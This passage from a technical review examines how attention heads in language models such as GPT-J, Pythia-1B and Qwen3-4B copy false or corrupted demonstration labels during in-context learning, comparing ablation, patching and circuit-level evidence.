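Halawi and colleagues conclude from GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, where overthinking is most pronounced, that late heads are more responsible for it than late MLPs. For language models in general, the evidence is one clear case and one weaker one. The GPT-NeoX result doesn't rule out a role for heads in that model, because its accuracy gap opens at layers 10 to 13 and the test removed heads only after layer 32. Heads in the 20 or so layers between may already have brought the false labels to the final position, and zeroing later heads could not undo that.

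### From repeated tokens to repeated classes

The search for individual heads started from induction heads, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) defines by their copying behaviour. After the sequence [A][B] and a later [A], an induction head predicts [B]. For example, if a text contains "violet anvil" and, some sentences later, "violet" again, the head attends from the second "violet" to "anvil" and makes "anvil" more probable as the next token.

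In the simplest version, the induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer. The earlier head adds information about the previous token to each token's vector, so the vector at "anvil" also encodes "after violet". At the second "violet", the induction head then attends to tokens whose vectors contain this information. The mechanism can also repeat sequences that did not occur in training.

Researchers can find such heads with meaningless text. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) used a sequence of $N = 1{,}000$ common tokens followed by an exact repeat of it, and gave each head an induction score:

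$$\text{induction score} = \frac{a_{N+1,\,2} + a_{N+2,\,3} + \dots + a_{2N-1,\,N}}{N-1}$$

Here $a_{i,j}$ is the attention from token $i$ to token $j$. Token $N+1$ repeats token 1, so at that position the head should attend to token 2, which followed token 1, and so on through the sequence. A head scores 1 if it always puts all its attention on the correct token.

Exact matching does not help with a classification prompt. If the last input is "beet" and that word has not appeared before, the head has nothing to match. It would have to match by class instead, attending to the labels that follow "tomato", "garlic" and "kale". If those labels are all "sport", the head would make "sport" more probable for "beet".

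Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads contribute to in-context learning well beyond literal repetition. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), Crosbie and Shutova studied Llama 3 8B and InternLM2-20B and concluded that induction heads use a "fuzzy" version of matching and copying. Removing even a small number of these heads lowered performance on abstract pattern tasks by up to about 32%, to near chance.

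*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) showed that heads can also copy something more abstract than a token. It identified a second kind of induction head that copies whole words. Removing these heads from Llama 2 7B quickly lowered its accuracy on translation, synonyms and antonyms, but the model could still copy nonsense tokens. A head that copies wrong labels copies a fixed word, but it needs abstraction to find which label to copy, because it has to recognise that "beet" and "tomato" belong together.

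### Three properties and one score

Halawi and colleagues define a false induction head as an attention head with three properties. It is label-attending, meaning it concentrates its attention on the labels of earlier demonstrations. It is class-sensitive, meaning it attends specifically to the labels that follow inputs of the same class as the question. It is also label-promoting, meaning it raises the probability of the labels it attends to.

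A head can have the first property without the second, or the reverse. Some heads attend to all the earlier labels regardless of class. Others pick out the demonstrations of the right class but do not attend to their labels. To find heads with both properties, the researchers computed a prefix-matching score for each head $h$:

$$\text{PM}^h = \sum_{i:\, C(x_i) = C(x)} a^h(x, y_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{c-1} \sum_{i:\, C(x_i) \neq C(x)} a^h(x, y_i)$$

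In this formula, $a^h(x, y_i)$ is the attention from the new input $x$ to the label $y_i$ of demonstration $i$, $C(x)$ is the true class of $x$, and $c$ is the number of labels. The first sum is the total attention on labels of the same class, and the second is the total on all other labels. These invented heads illustrate the formula in a task with three labels.

| Head | Attention on same-class labels | Attention on other labels | Score |
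|---|---|---|---|
| Attends to labels of the right class | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 − 0.1/2 = 0.55 |
| Attends to all labels equally | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.6/2 = 0 |
| Attends to the inputs "tomato" and "garlic" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attends to labels of the wrong classes | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 − 0.8/2 = −0.3 |

The first head's remaining attention of 0.3 falls on tokens that are not labels, so it does not affect the score. The second head ignores class. With three equally common classes, there are twice as many labels from other classes as from the right one, so this head puts twice as much attention on them. Dividing by $c-1$ corrects for this and gives the head a score of zero.

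"Prefix-matching score" also has an older meaning: the induction score on repeated tokens. A head could score high on one measure and low on the other, because recognising a repeated token does not require knowledge of plants or sports.

Halawi and colleagues averaged the new score over false-label prompts from their toy word-sorting task. In GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, the score was low in the early layers and rose around the critical layers. In GPT-NeoX, therefore, heads with the right attention pattern appear some 20 layers before the part removed in the late-head test. This makes it more plausible that the test started at too late a layer in that model, though the rise is only a correlation.

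The score does not depend on whether the labels are false. A head that attends by class in the same way after correct demonstrations would copy the true label. The researchers suggest that the effect appears late because the model does not encode whether each demonstration is correct until the critical layers. But a false induction head would need only the classes of the earlier inputs and the new one, and this information may not be available to the heads until the middle of the model.

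### Removing five heads from GPT-J

To test whether such heads cause the copying, Halawi and colleagues zeroed the five with the highest prefix-matching scores in GPT-J, about 1% of its 448 heads. This shrank the accuracy gap under permuted labels by more than 38% on average over the 14 datasets, and lowered accuracy after correct demonstrations only slightly. They had chosen the heads using only the toy task, with words such as "hockey" and "garlic", so the result cannot come from fitting the choice to the test data, which included film reviews and encyclopedia articles.

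The average weights every dataset's percentage equally, regardless of the size of its gap. Three datasets show how much the figures can leave out. Gaps and changes are in percentage points, and the last column is calculated from the others.

| Dataset | Gap, full model | Gap, five heads removed | Reduction | Change after correct labels | Change after permuted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (inference) | 6.2 | 0.3 | 95% | +1.9 | +7.8 |
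| DBPedia (topics) | 35.5 | 27.7 | 22% | +2.1 | +9.9 |
| Ethos (hate speech) | 40.2 | 31.8 | 21% | −6.0 | +2.4 |

The gap on RTE almost disappeared, but it was small to begin with, so the 22% reduction on DBPedia was larger in absolute terms. On SST-2, the ablation removed about 55% of the 53-point gap, or 29 points.

Removing the heads shrank the gap by nearly the same percentage on DBPedia and Ethos, but for different reasons. On DBPedia, accuracy rose after both kinds of demonstrations, and rose more after false ones. On Ethos, 6.0 of the 8.4 points by which the gap shrank came from lower accuracy after correct demonstrations. Accuracy after correct demonstrations also fell by 4.1 points on a second hate speech dataset and by 9.2 on TweetEval-Atheism, which asks whether a tweet supports atheism. On these tasks, the heads seem to help when the labels are correct, as one would expect of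 heads that copy labels whether or not they are correct.

As a control, Halawi and colleagues zeroed five heads chosen at random. This barely improved accuracy after false demonstrations. It widened the gap by 8% on SST-2 and by 11% on the news topics of AG News. On MRPC it narrowed the gap by 23%, compared with 62% for the selected heads. The effect therefore doesn't come from removing just any five heads. The control is weaker evidence about why the selected heads matter, because randomly chosen heads will often attend little to labels. A stricter control would remove heads that attend equally to labels of every class. If removing those heads made much less difference, class matching would probably explain why the selected heads matter.

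### Half-correct and random labels

Zeroing the same five heads had less effect when only half of the labels were wrong. The gap shrank by 15% on average, but it grew on five datasets, by between 5% on Ethos and 36% on the second hate speech dataset. RTE alone explains why zeroing random heads apparently widened the gap by 13% on average, which makes the selected heads look much better by comparison. Random heads widened the RTE gap by 218%, a figure consistent with a gap of 1.1 points that grew by 2.4. This one result adds almost 16 percentage points to the average widening over 14 datasets, and without it the gap would have shrunk slightly on average.

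With random labels, the outcome varied just as much. Removing the selected heads eliminated the gap on SST-2 but widened it by 29% on the medical question pairs.

Removing a class-sensitive head plausibly has a weaker effect with half-correct labels, because inputs of the right class are then followed by two different labels. In the toy task, some plants are labelled "plant/vegetable" and others "sport". A head that attends equally to both labels makes both more probable, so removing it need not favour the true one. The head's effect depends on which label it promotes more, and this may differ between heads. *Not all induction heads are created equal* (Saanum and Schulz, 2025) found that when a token has had several different successors, induction heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B follow diverse strategies that depend on the context. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context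 Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) found that even one corrupted demonstration can substantially lower performance on tasks where the model must infer a rule.

### Whether the heads promote the false labels

The prefix-matching score measures only where a head looks. A head could attend to a label and then write something unrelated into the residual stream, or even make that label less probable. Halawi and colleagues therefore checked the third property separately, again on the toy task. They applied the logit lens to the output of each head by itself and computed

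$$\text{false label promoting score} = \Delta\,\text{logit}(\text{permuted label}) - \Delta\,\text{logit}(\text{correct label})$$

In a prompt that labels plants as "sport", a head's score for "beet" is positive if the head raises "sport" more than "plant/vegetable". The five heads averaged 6.5, about 16 standard deviations above the mean of 100 random sets of five heads (−0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.41). The researchers had not used this score to choose the five heads, so it is an independent check on what those heads do.

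The size of the score needs more caution than its sign, because the test rescales each head's output as if it were the whole residual stream. A head that adds very little to the stream gets the same score as one that adds a lot in the same direction. In the full model, a difference of 6.5 logits would multiply the odds of the permuted label against the correct one by about 665. Here, it shows that the heads push strongly towards the false label relative to their own output, but not how far they move the final answer. The ablation is better evidence for that because it removes each head's output at its actual size.

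### Why setting a head to zero can mislead

Setting a head's output to zero removes both the information it carries about a particular prompt and its usual contribution to the residual stream. Suppose a head adds 5.0 to some direction of the stream on ordinary text and 5.5 after false demonstrations. Only the difference of 0.5 comes from the false labels, but zeroing removes all 5.5. Later layers were trained on a stream that contains roughly 5.0, so zeroing gives them input unlike any in training. Halawi and colleagues acknowledge that this can lower performance overall, and it might account for some of the losses after correct demonstrations. They suggest replacing each head's output with its average.

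Using an average has its own difficulties because the average depends on the text used to compute it. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) studied MLP neurons in GPT-2 Small that respond strongly to repeated text. One neuron normally had an activation of about 9 on such text. This fell only to about 8 when the researchers replaced the attention of the strongest induction head with its average for repeated text, but to roughly 4 when they made the head attend to the start of the text instead. They suspect that the head emits a general signal that text is repeating, which the average preserves even though it loses the particular token.

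False induction heads might emit a similar signal. Replacing their output with its average over prompts with false labels would then leave the signal in place, while using an average over ordinary text would remove most of it. The choice of ablation can also change which head appears to matter, as in a LessWrong post about Gemma-2-2B titled *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this*. Activation patching from a matched prompt with correct labels avoids part of the problem because the replacement comes from a real run of the model.

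Ablation can also understate what a head does if other heads make up for its absence. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) found that removing any induction head except the strongest from a small transformer made almost no difference to accuracy. Even without the strongest, the weaker heads together reached about 98%. The researchers measured what each head could do alone by switching off all the others in the second layer. Halawi and colleagues tested their five heads as a group, so their result doesn't show how much each contributes or whether any one of them would be enough.

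### The rest of the gap

On average, more than 60% of GPT-J's accuracy gap remained after the ablation, possibly because five heads are too few. When Halawi and colleagues removed 15, 35 and then 75 heads in order of their prefix-matching scores, performance on the toy task continued to improve. This suggests that label copying extends well beyond the top five heads, although 75 is about 17% of the model's heads and the researchers had ranked them on the same toy task. A broad spread would also fit earlier pruning work by Bansal and colleagues. According to *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), they found that a model's ability to copy declined almost linearly as they removed heads, starting with those that copied least.

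However, the late-head experiment limits how much of the gap additional late heads could explain. Zeroing every head after layer 16 reduced GPT-J's average gap from 28.1 to 16.9 points, or by 40%. This is hardly more than the reduction from zeroing the five heads, though the two percentages are not strictly comparable because the figure for the five heads is an average of each dataset's percentage reduction. Much of the remaining gap therefore seems to come from layers up to the 16th, where the logit lens also shows a gap of 16.3 points. Any heads responsible for it would have to be near or before the critical layers.

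Some of the gap may not involve copying individual labels. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the demonstrated task. In all 12 models tested, removing the function-vector heads substantially lowered few-shot accuracy, while removing induction heads had a limited effect. The difference was greater in larger models. The limited effect of removing induction heads conflicts with the large losses that Crosbie and Shutova found. The 2025 paper attributes its disagreement with earlier work to differences in method.

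If function-vector heads are equally important under permuted labels, a model could represent a rule such as "label plants as sport" without looking up the label of any particular plant. The prefix-matching score would then be poorly suited to finding the heads involved, because a head that gathers the rule from all the demonstrations, attending equally to the labels of every class, would score zero.

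## Later head-level studies of label copying and conflicting examples

Zeroing five heads in GPT-J narrowed the accuracy gap, but it also removed whatever those heads contribute on ordinary prompts. Several later studies used activation patching instead, and tested newer models and other kinds of misleading prompts. Their results bear on whether false induction heads are a special kind of head or ordinary label-reading heads that receive wrong labels.

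### Activation patching

Patching starts from two prompts that match token for token except in one respect, such as whether the demonstration labels are correct or false. The researcher runs the model on both prompts and stores its activations, then runs the false prompt again and replaces one activation (for example, the output of a single head at the last token) with the stored value from the correct prompt. The later layers compute as usual. If the model now gives the right answer, the information in that activation was enough to restore it.

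A component is sufficient for an effect if changing that component alone produces the effect. It is necessary if the effect disappears without it. Two hypothetical pairs of heads show how a component can be one without being the other.

| Arrangement | Copying without head A | Copying without head B | Copying with only one head |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B each copy the false label, and either is strong enough to change the answer | Continues | Continues | Continues |
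| A finds the class of each example, and B uses it to choose a label | Stops | Stops | Stops |

In the first arrangement, either head alone is sufficient to cause the error. Inserting one head's output from the false prompt into the correct run would cause the error, but removing only that head from the false run would not prevent it. In the second arrangement, both heads are necessary to cause the error.

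Patching can also succeed trivially if it covers too much. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, consider two prompts that differ only in their labels. They prove that if a researcher replaces everything other tokens can read from the label tokens, at every layer, with the corresponding values from the other prompt, the model must give exactly the other prompt's answer, even if it is untrained. Researchers can therefore locate a mechanism only with patches restricted to some layers or heads.

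### Four heads in Pythia-1B

In Liu's runs, Pythia-1B gave "dog" a probability of 0.443 with balanced labels but only 0.048 when every demonstration was labelled "cat". Patching the attention outputs of layers 7, 10 and 11 raised it to 0.431. Liu puts the recovery at 98.4%, with a confidence interval of 84 to 112%. The balanced run is a low standard, because its accuracy on dogs was only 56%.

Recovery depended heavily on which layers were chosen. Liu tried all 560 ways of picking three of the model's 16 layers, and the average recovery was 18%. Only 1.4% of the combinations exceeded 80%, and the ten best all included layer 7. The recovery also held on new orderings of the demonstrations, but every ordering used the same eight, so this check does not show that the result extends to different demonstrations.

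Liu then patched single heads, ranked them by how much each recovered, and patched the best ones together.

| Heads patched (of 128) | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% |
| 2 | 39.1% |
| 4 | 87.6% |
| 8 | 129.8% |

A recovery above 100% means that "dog" became more probable than in the balanced run.

By contrast, ablation left the probability of "dog" near zero and lowered accuracy with balanced labels. Liu zeroed the heads that ranked highest on direct logit attribution, which measures how much a head's own output raises "cat" relative to "dog". Liu concludes that these heads promote labels in general, and that a few heads are sufficient to restore the answer but not necessary for the copying, since other heads can take over when they are missing.

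The two experiments are less comparable than this conclusion implies. Of the two heads that Liu names as having the highest attribution, head 5 of layer 10 and head 2 of layer 11, only the first is among the four heads in the patching result. The interventions also differ, because a patched head adds support for "dog" from a prompt that contains "dog" as a label, whereas zeroing only removes support for "cat". Zeroing could therefore fail even if no other head took over, because little else in the prompt makes "dog" a likely answer. Zeroing the same four heads would be a fairer test of whether they are necessary.

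### One corrupted demonstration among several

With false labels on film reviews, the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training. Jiao and colleagues removed this conflict by choosing two tasks on which models perform at chance without demonstrations. The model infers an arithmetic operation in one task and learns invented words, such as "blimontar glemorax" for "red hat", in the other. The researchers corrupted one demonstration and left the rest correct, as in this example with invented numbers.

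| Text in the prompt | Operation |
|---|---|
| 3 ? 5 = 8 | Addition |
| 2 ? 7 = 9 | Addition |
| 4 ? 6 = 24 | Multiplication (corrupted) |
| 1 ? 8 = 9 | Addition |
| 6 ? 3 = | 9 by addition, 18 by multiplication |

The researchers tested two Qwen3 and two Llama 3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. One corrupted demonstration lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by up to 58 points. Accuracy still fell when seven of eight demonstrations were correct. The losses also depended on the position of the corrupted demonstration, although the order of the demonstrations carries no information about the rule.

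Among the arithmetic answers that changed from right to wrong, 81% in Qwen3-4B and 71% in Llama-3.2-3B followed the corrupted rule. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of possible operations. With three operations, a model that picked one of the two wrong ones at random would match the corrupted rule half the time.

These errors require more than copying a label. In the example, no demonstration contains the answer "18", so a head that only copies answers from the prompt could not produce it. The model has to infer multiplication from one demonstration and apply it to new numbers.

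Jiao and colleagues trained linear probes on the residual stream to find where each operation appears. With one corrupted demonstration, the probes detected both the correct and the corrupted operation, most clearly in the early-to-middle layers. They then applied the logit lens to prompts that asked for the operation itself. Both operations had negligible probability in the early layers and became probable together in the late layers.

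This pattern differs from overthinking because stopping early would hardly have changed the relative probabilities of the correct and corrupted operations. In the published example, both probabilities peaked at an earlier layer, at 0.517 for the correct operation and 0.297 for the corrupted one. In the last layer, they were 0.393 and 0.221. The correct operation was about 1.7 to 1.8 times as probable at both layers. These are averages, however, and the order could have reversed on individual prompts.

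### Vulnerability heads and susceptible heads

Jiao and colleagues propose that some heads create the conflict between the rules and others later fail to resolve it. Vulnerability heads pay a lot of attention to a particular demonstration and change their output strongly when that demonstration is corrupted. For head $h$ and demonstration $p$, the score is

$$V_h^{(p)} = A_h^{(p)} \cdot \frac{\lVert o_h^{\text{corrupt}} - o_h^{\text{clean}} \rVert}{\lVert o_h^{\text{clean}} \rVert}$$

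where $A_h^{(p)}$ is the head's average attention to the tokens of the demonstration, and $o_h$ is the head's output just before the answer, with and without the corruption. These heads are concentrated in the early-to-middle layers.

Susceptible heads are concentrated in the late layers. Their score measures how much a head's direct support for the correct rule falls when one demonstration is corrupted:

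$$\text{susceptibility}_h = d_h^{\text{clean}} - d_h^{\text{corrupt}}$$

Here $d_h$ is the amount by which the head raises the logit of the correct rule above that of the corrupted one.

Neither score shows that a head causes errors, so the researchers also ablated the highest-scoring heads. The table gives the relative percentage change in performance on the arithmetic task after ablating 5, 8 and 10 heads. A relative gain of 10% would raise an accuracy of 50% to 55%.

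| Model | Vulnerability heads | Susceptible heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.6, 4.9, 8.5 | 10.3, 8.4, 8.2 | −0.9, −2.3, −4.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.9, 0.9, 1.6 | 1.6, 1.9, 1.9 | −0.4, −2.1, −4.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0, 11.1, 8.2 | 0.9, 4.3, 1.3 | −0.7, −2.2, −4.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.9, 4.6, 2.0 | 1.3, 2.0, 1.4 | −0.9, −2.6, −4.9 |

The selected heads clearly differ from random ones, since removing random heads lowered performance in every case. But only two of the four models showed the gain of more than 10% that the paper emphasises. In Qwen3-4B, where 81% of the new errors followed the corrupted rule, no ablation improved performance by as much as 2%. The selected heads may contribute to that model's errors, but either something else must cause most of them, or other heads must compensate when these are removed.

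Susceptible heads seem fairly general. In Qwen3-4B, 10 of the top 20 were the same on both tasks, compared with 4 of the top 20 vulnerability heads. Ablating ten susceptible heads found on the invented-word task improved performance on the arithmetic task by 3.8% on average across the models.

A head that adds up the evidence from eight demonstrations should support the correct rule less when one of them contradicts it. A high susceptibility score alone therefore doesn't show that a head is faulty, because it could reflect either this reasonable response or an excessive one.

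### Storing a class with each label

Gao and Gao studied labels with no meaning of their own. Their prompts contained up to twelve short texts with labels such as "foo" and "bar", so the models had to learn the mapping from the demonstrations. They tested Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, all without instruction tuning. They measured the margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the other label, in nats. An increase of one nat multiplies the odds of the right label by about 2.7.

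Their account builds on a three-step circuit that Hakaze Cho and others published at ICLR 2025. In that circuit, the model encodes each text, combines the encoding with the label that follows the text, and copies labels whose stored texts resemble the question. Gao and Gao identify groups of heads for these steps and add a mechanism that switches the copying on. These are the main groups in Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers.

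| Group | Heads | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | 16 in layers 1 to 9 | Detect that a label has appeared before |
| Writer heads | About 20 in layers 10 to 23 | Add the class of each text to the label after it |
| Query heads | 2 in layers 22 and 23 | Encode the class of the new text at the last token |
| Reader heads | About 90 in the upper layers | Find labels stored with the same class and copy them |
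| Brake heads | 24 in layers 22 to 34 | Lower the score of the most recent label |

At each earlier token, a head matches against one vector, the key, and copies from another, the value. Gao and Gao found that a label token holds the class of the preceding text in its key and the identity of the label in its value.

Two changes to the prompt separate the effects of the heads' keys and values. Swapping "foo" and "bar" throughout lowered the margin in Qwen3-4B by 7.18 nats, because the other label was now correct. Patching only the values that eight of the sharpest reader heads take from the label tokens reproduced 2.16 nats of this drop, while patching only the keys slightly raised the margin. Replacing one text with a text of the other class, without changing the labels, lowered the margin by 2.87 nats. This time, patching only the keys of the same eight heads reproduced 0.55 nats of the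 drop, while patching only the values slightly raised the margin. When the new text belonged to the same class as the old one, the margin hardly moved.

The effect is spread across many writer heads. None accounted for more than 5% of it, and ablating six of them had no more impact than ablating six random heads from the same layers. The evidence for writer heads as a group is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular one.

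### Matching labels and copying them

When the model reaches the new text, the reader heads compare its class with the stored keys. Gao and Gao describe the share of attention that a reader gives to the matching labels as

$$\text{share} = \frac{k\,e^{s}}{e^{z} + r + (n - k) + k\,e^{s}}$$

where $n$ is the number of labels in the demonstrations, $k$ is how many of them match, and $s$ is the attention score of a matching label, counting from zero for a label that doesn't match. The term $r$ covers the other tokens, and $z$ is the score of the first position in the prompt. That position serves as an attention sink, a place where a head puts attention that it does not use elsewhere.

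The formula follows directly from how attention works. The empirical claim is that a few fixed constants per head describe what the head does across different prompts. With constants fitted on twelve demonstrations, the formula came within 0.1 of the measured share for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen3-4B. It failed on prompts with eighteen demonstrations, where the median error was 0.15. Each reader gives the matching labels a nearly fixed total amount of attention, so additional demonstrations divide this amount instead of increasing it.

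Ablating twenty readers together lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, while ablating twenty random heads changed it by 0.02. No single reader was necessary, since ablating any one of them lowered the margin by at most 0.09 nats. Patching in the outputs of twenty readers from a prompt with a changed class reproduced about 60% of the effect of the change, so the effect passes largely, but not entirely, through these heads.

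There are many readers partly because each has a small effect on the output. No head in Qwen3-4B directly changed the margin by more than 0.2 nats, so a margin of 1.3 nats requires at least seven heads. But when the researchers removed seventeen of the twenty readers and multiplied the output of the other three by four, this recovered only about half of the loss with one set of labels and less with the other. The removed heads must have supplied information that the remaining three lacked.

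### The gate and the brake heads

Most text contains no demonstrations, so a model that always copied earlier labels would often be wrong. Gao and Gao found that the readers become active mainly when at least one label has appeared twice. Qwen3-4B retrieved the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60 to 80% with two and 96% with six.

Duplicate-token heads detect the repetition, and other heads carry the signal to the last token, where it appears as a single direction in the residual stream. The researchers call this direction the gate. It mainly lowers the sink's score $z$, which frees attention for the labels. In an invented example with twelve labels, six of them matching, and with $s = 2$ and $r = 0$, the matching labels receive 10% of the attention when $z = 6$ and 63% when $z = 3$.

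The researchers tested this by adding the gate direction to prompts in which no label repeats. At the strength the model itself uses, this lowered the sink's score relative to a matching label by 1.75 to 3.65 nats in three strong readers, while a random direction changed it by at most 0.2. The origin of the gate is less certain. Ablating all sixteen duplicate-token heads removed only about half of the difference between prompts with and without repeated labels. In SmolLM3 and Llama, the ablation did not change the answers as expected from the circuit.

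Reader heads attend more to later labels, and brake heads offset this by working against the last label. Ablating 24 brake heads raised Qwen's margin by 1.39 nats, nearly tripling it, but the model then tended to favor whichever label came last.

### Labels that have their own meaning

Flipped labels add the ordinary meaning of the words to this process. Gao and Gao tested it with labels such as "animal" and "food", first used normally and then exchanged. In both versions they counted the label given by the demonstrations as correct. They split the two margins into a part that follows the demonstrations, $R$, and a part that follows the meaning of the words, $P$:

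$$R = \frac{m_{\text{normal}} + m_{\text{flipped}}}{2}, \qquad P = \frac{m_{\text{normal}} - m_{\text{flipped}}}{2}$$

For Qwen3-4B, the margins were 5.40 and 0.35 nats, which gives an $R$ of about 2.9 and a $P$ of about 2.5. The two add up with normal labels but oppose each other with flipped labels, where the demonstrations have a slightly larger effect.

When the researchers disabled all heads at the last token except those from the "foo" and "bar" experiments, only a quarter to a half of $R$ remained. They then searched for more heads to keep, and many of those they found also attend to matching labels. With 189 of Qwen's 1,152 heads active, $R$ was no longer clearly different from the full model's, whereas a random set of the same size preserved none of it. The researchers had chosen the added heads on prompts of this kind. All heads still worked normally at earlier tokens, so the result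 covers how the model reads the labels, not how it stores them.

The outcome also depends on what replaces the disabled heads' output. When the replacement was an average over ordinary text, even the selected heads preserved nothing in a test with arbitrary labels. The researchers had to use averages from closely matched prompts, and they corrected an early version that mixed different label pairs.

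Most of $P$ comes from outside the label-reading circuit, and some late heads reduce it. Disabling the late heads outside the selected set raised $P$ by about 2 nats in all three models. This suggests another reason why removing GPT-J's late heads helped after demonstrations with permuted labels. Some of those heads may have copied false labels, while others may have weakened the influence of the words' ordinary meaning. The late-head experiment in GPT-J cannot separate these effects.

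Gao and Gao's full account covers two-class classification of short texts in models with three to four billion parameters. They found the same kinds of heads in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They did not test long answers or instruction-following tasks.

### Function-vector heads and denoising heads

Some heads help a model use demonstrations without copying a particular label. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* identified function-vector heads by patching them into prompts with false demonstrations. The researchers averaged a head's output over correct prompts for one task, shuffled the labels in other prompts, and inserted the average:

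$$S_{FV} = p(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt, head set to its average}) - p(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt})$$

where $y$ is the right answer. A high score means that the head's average output can partly repair the prompt. Because the average comes from many prompts, it carries information about the task more than about individual demonstrations.

Function-vector heads are rarely the strongest induction heads, but they tend to have high induction scores, which complicates ablation. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads reduced accuracy no more than removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still caused large losses.

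The study also explains part of its disagreement with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* by a difference in what was measured. The older paper measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which is a different ability from answering correctly after ten demonstrations. By the older paper's measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models.

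These results are compatible with an important role for Gao and Gao's readers. The 2025 study identified induction heads with repeated random tokens, which test for exact matching. Readers match by class, so they may not score highly on that test. In Llama-3.2-3B, the heads with the highest induction scores suppressed some readers by keeping those readers' attention on the sink. The 2025 ablations also used correct demonstrations, so they do not measure how much function-vector heads contribute to errors when labels are permuted.

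Another group of heads changes how the model encodes the question. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanism of Task-Oriented Information Removal in In-Context Learning*, argue that demonstrations help a model discard information irrelevant to the task. They trained a filter that keeps only a small subspace of the residual stream and makes the model give task answers without demonstrations. They then looked for "denoising heads", whose removal reduced the share of variation in that subspace. In the example they examined, a denoising head attends mostly to the question and very little to the earlier labels. Denoising heads rarely overlap with induction heads.

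Their importance is clearest when the correct label is missing from the demonstrations, so no head can copy it. The table shows Llama-3.2-1B's percent accuracy, averaged over six classification datasets.

| Demonstrations | Full model | Without denoising heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random sample | 71.0 | 55.0 | 67.3 |
| Right label missing | 14.5 | 1.1 | 10.7 |

In Llama 3 8B, accuracy with the right label missing fell from 21.7% to 7.5%, although the researchers searched only 7 of its 32 layers for denoising heads. Random labels weakened the filtering but did not stop it. Demonstrations with wrong labels can therefore still help a model focus on the task, which may be one reason random labels sometimes do little harm.

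### Whether false induction heads are special

The later studies suggest that false induction heads are ordinary label readers. In Gao and Gao's circuit, a label token stores the class of its text and the identity of the label, and a reader retrieves the label by matching the class. None of these steps requires the pairing to be correct. If the prompt labels a hostile review "Positive", a reader that matches hostile reviews will copy "Positive". Liu's ablation also supports this view, since removing heads that promoted the repeated label also lowered accuracy with balanced labels.

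The strongest evidence for special heads is that removing the five heads from GPT-J helped after false demonstrations and did little damage after correct ones. Ordinary reader heads could produce the same asymmetry. To illustrate this with the margins of Qwen3-4B, suppose an ablation removed all of $R$ and left $P$ unchanged. The table gives the margin in favour of the ordinary meaning, in nats.

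| Labels in the prompt | Full model | Without $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Flipped | −0.35 | 2.5 |

The readers work the same way after flipped and normal labels, but removing them corrects the answer only after flipped ones. After normal labels, the answer stays correct and the model becomes less confident. On harder tasks, where the words' meaning helps less, removing readers should also lower accuracy after correct demonstrations. This fits the losses that the five-head ablation caused on the hate speech datasets.

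Liu objects that false induction heads cannot explain why models spread their probability over five nonsense labels, because there is no single label to copy. This rules out a head that copies only one word, but a head that attends to several labels at once would make all of them more probable. Liu also describes the result as consistent with a broader form of induction. The arithmetic errors that Jiao and colleagues found are harder to attribute to label-reading heads, because the wrong answer does not have to appear in the prompt.

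Arbitrary labels would allow a direct test of the five heads in GPT-J. If the heads read labels in general, removing them should lower accuracy on prompts that use "foo" and "bar" correctly and consistently, because the model cannot rely on the labels' meanings. If the heads respond specifically to false labels, accuracy should stay about the same. None of the later studies included GPT-J.

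## How copying changes with more examples, larger models and instruction tuning

If ordinary label-reading heads do the copying, its strength should depend on how many labels the prompt contains and how much weight they have relative to the words' usual meaning. Adding demonstrations adds labels, while using a larger model or training it further may change their weight.

### More demonstrations

With no demonstrations, the correct and permuted versions of a prompt are identical, so the accuracy gap starts at zero. As Halawi and colleagues added demonstrations, the gap grew in GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and GPT-2 XL, though the range for GPT-2 XL was shorter, at up to 20 demonstrations. GPT-J's permuted score also doubled by 40 demonstrations, so the growing usefulness of correct demonstrations was not the only reason the gap widened.

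The effect of permuted labels can build up in this way because every demonstration of a class supports the same wrong answer. If a prompt contains twelve plants, a permutation gives all twelve the same wrong label, such as "sport". Random labels in a three-class task would give each label to about four plants, and the split tends to become more even as plants are added, so extra demonstrations don't strengthen the case for any particular label.

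In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) found that accuracy with randomly labeled demonstrations stayed roughly level between 8 and 32 demonstrations. In larger models, the accuracy gap between random and correct labels still widened, because correct demonstrations helped more as their number grew. A widening gap therefore doesn't always mean that harm is increasing.

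Raising the share of wrong labels changed GPT-J's accuracy gradually, but Qwen3-8B's recognition of dogs dropped from 42% to zero when Liu changed the last of eight labels to "cat". Pythia-1B declined more smoothly. Liu suggests that Qwen3-8B, the larger model, crosses a threshold, but notes that the claim needs data from other models of this size.

The last step also differs from the earlier ones because the eighth "cat" replaces the only remaining "dog" in the prompt. The effect of a single "dog" label depended heavily on its position, so the 42% average may combine orderings in which the model nearly always succeeds with others in which it nearly always fails.

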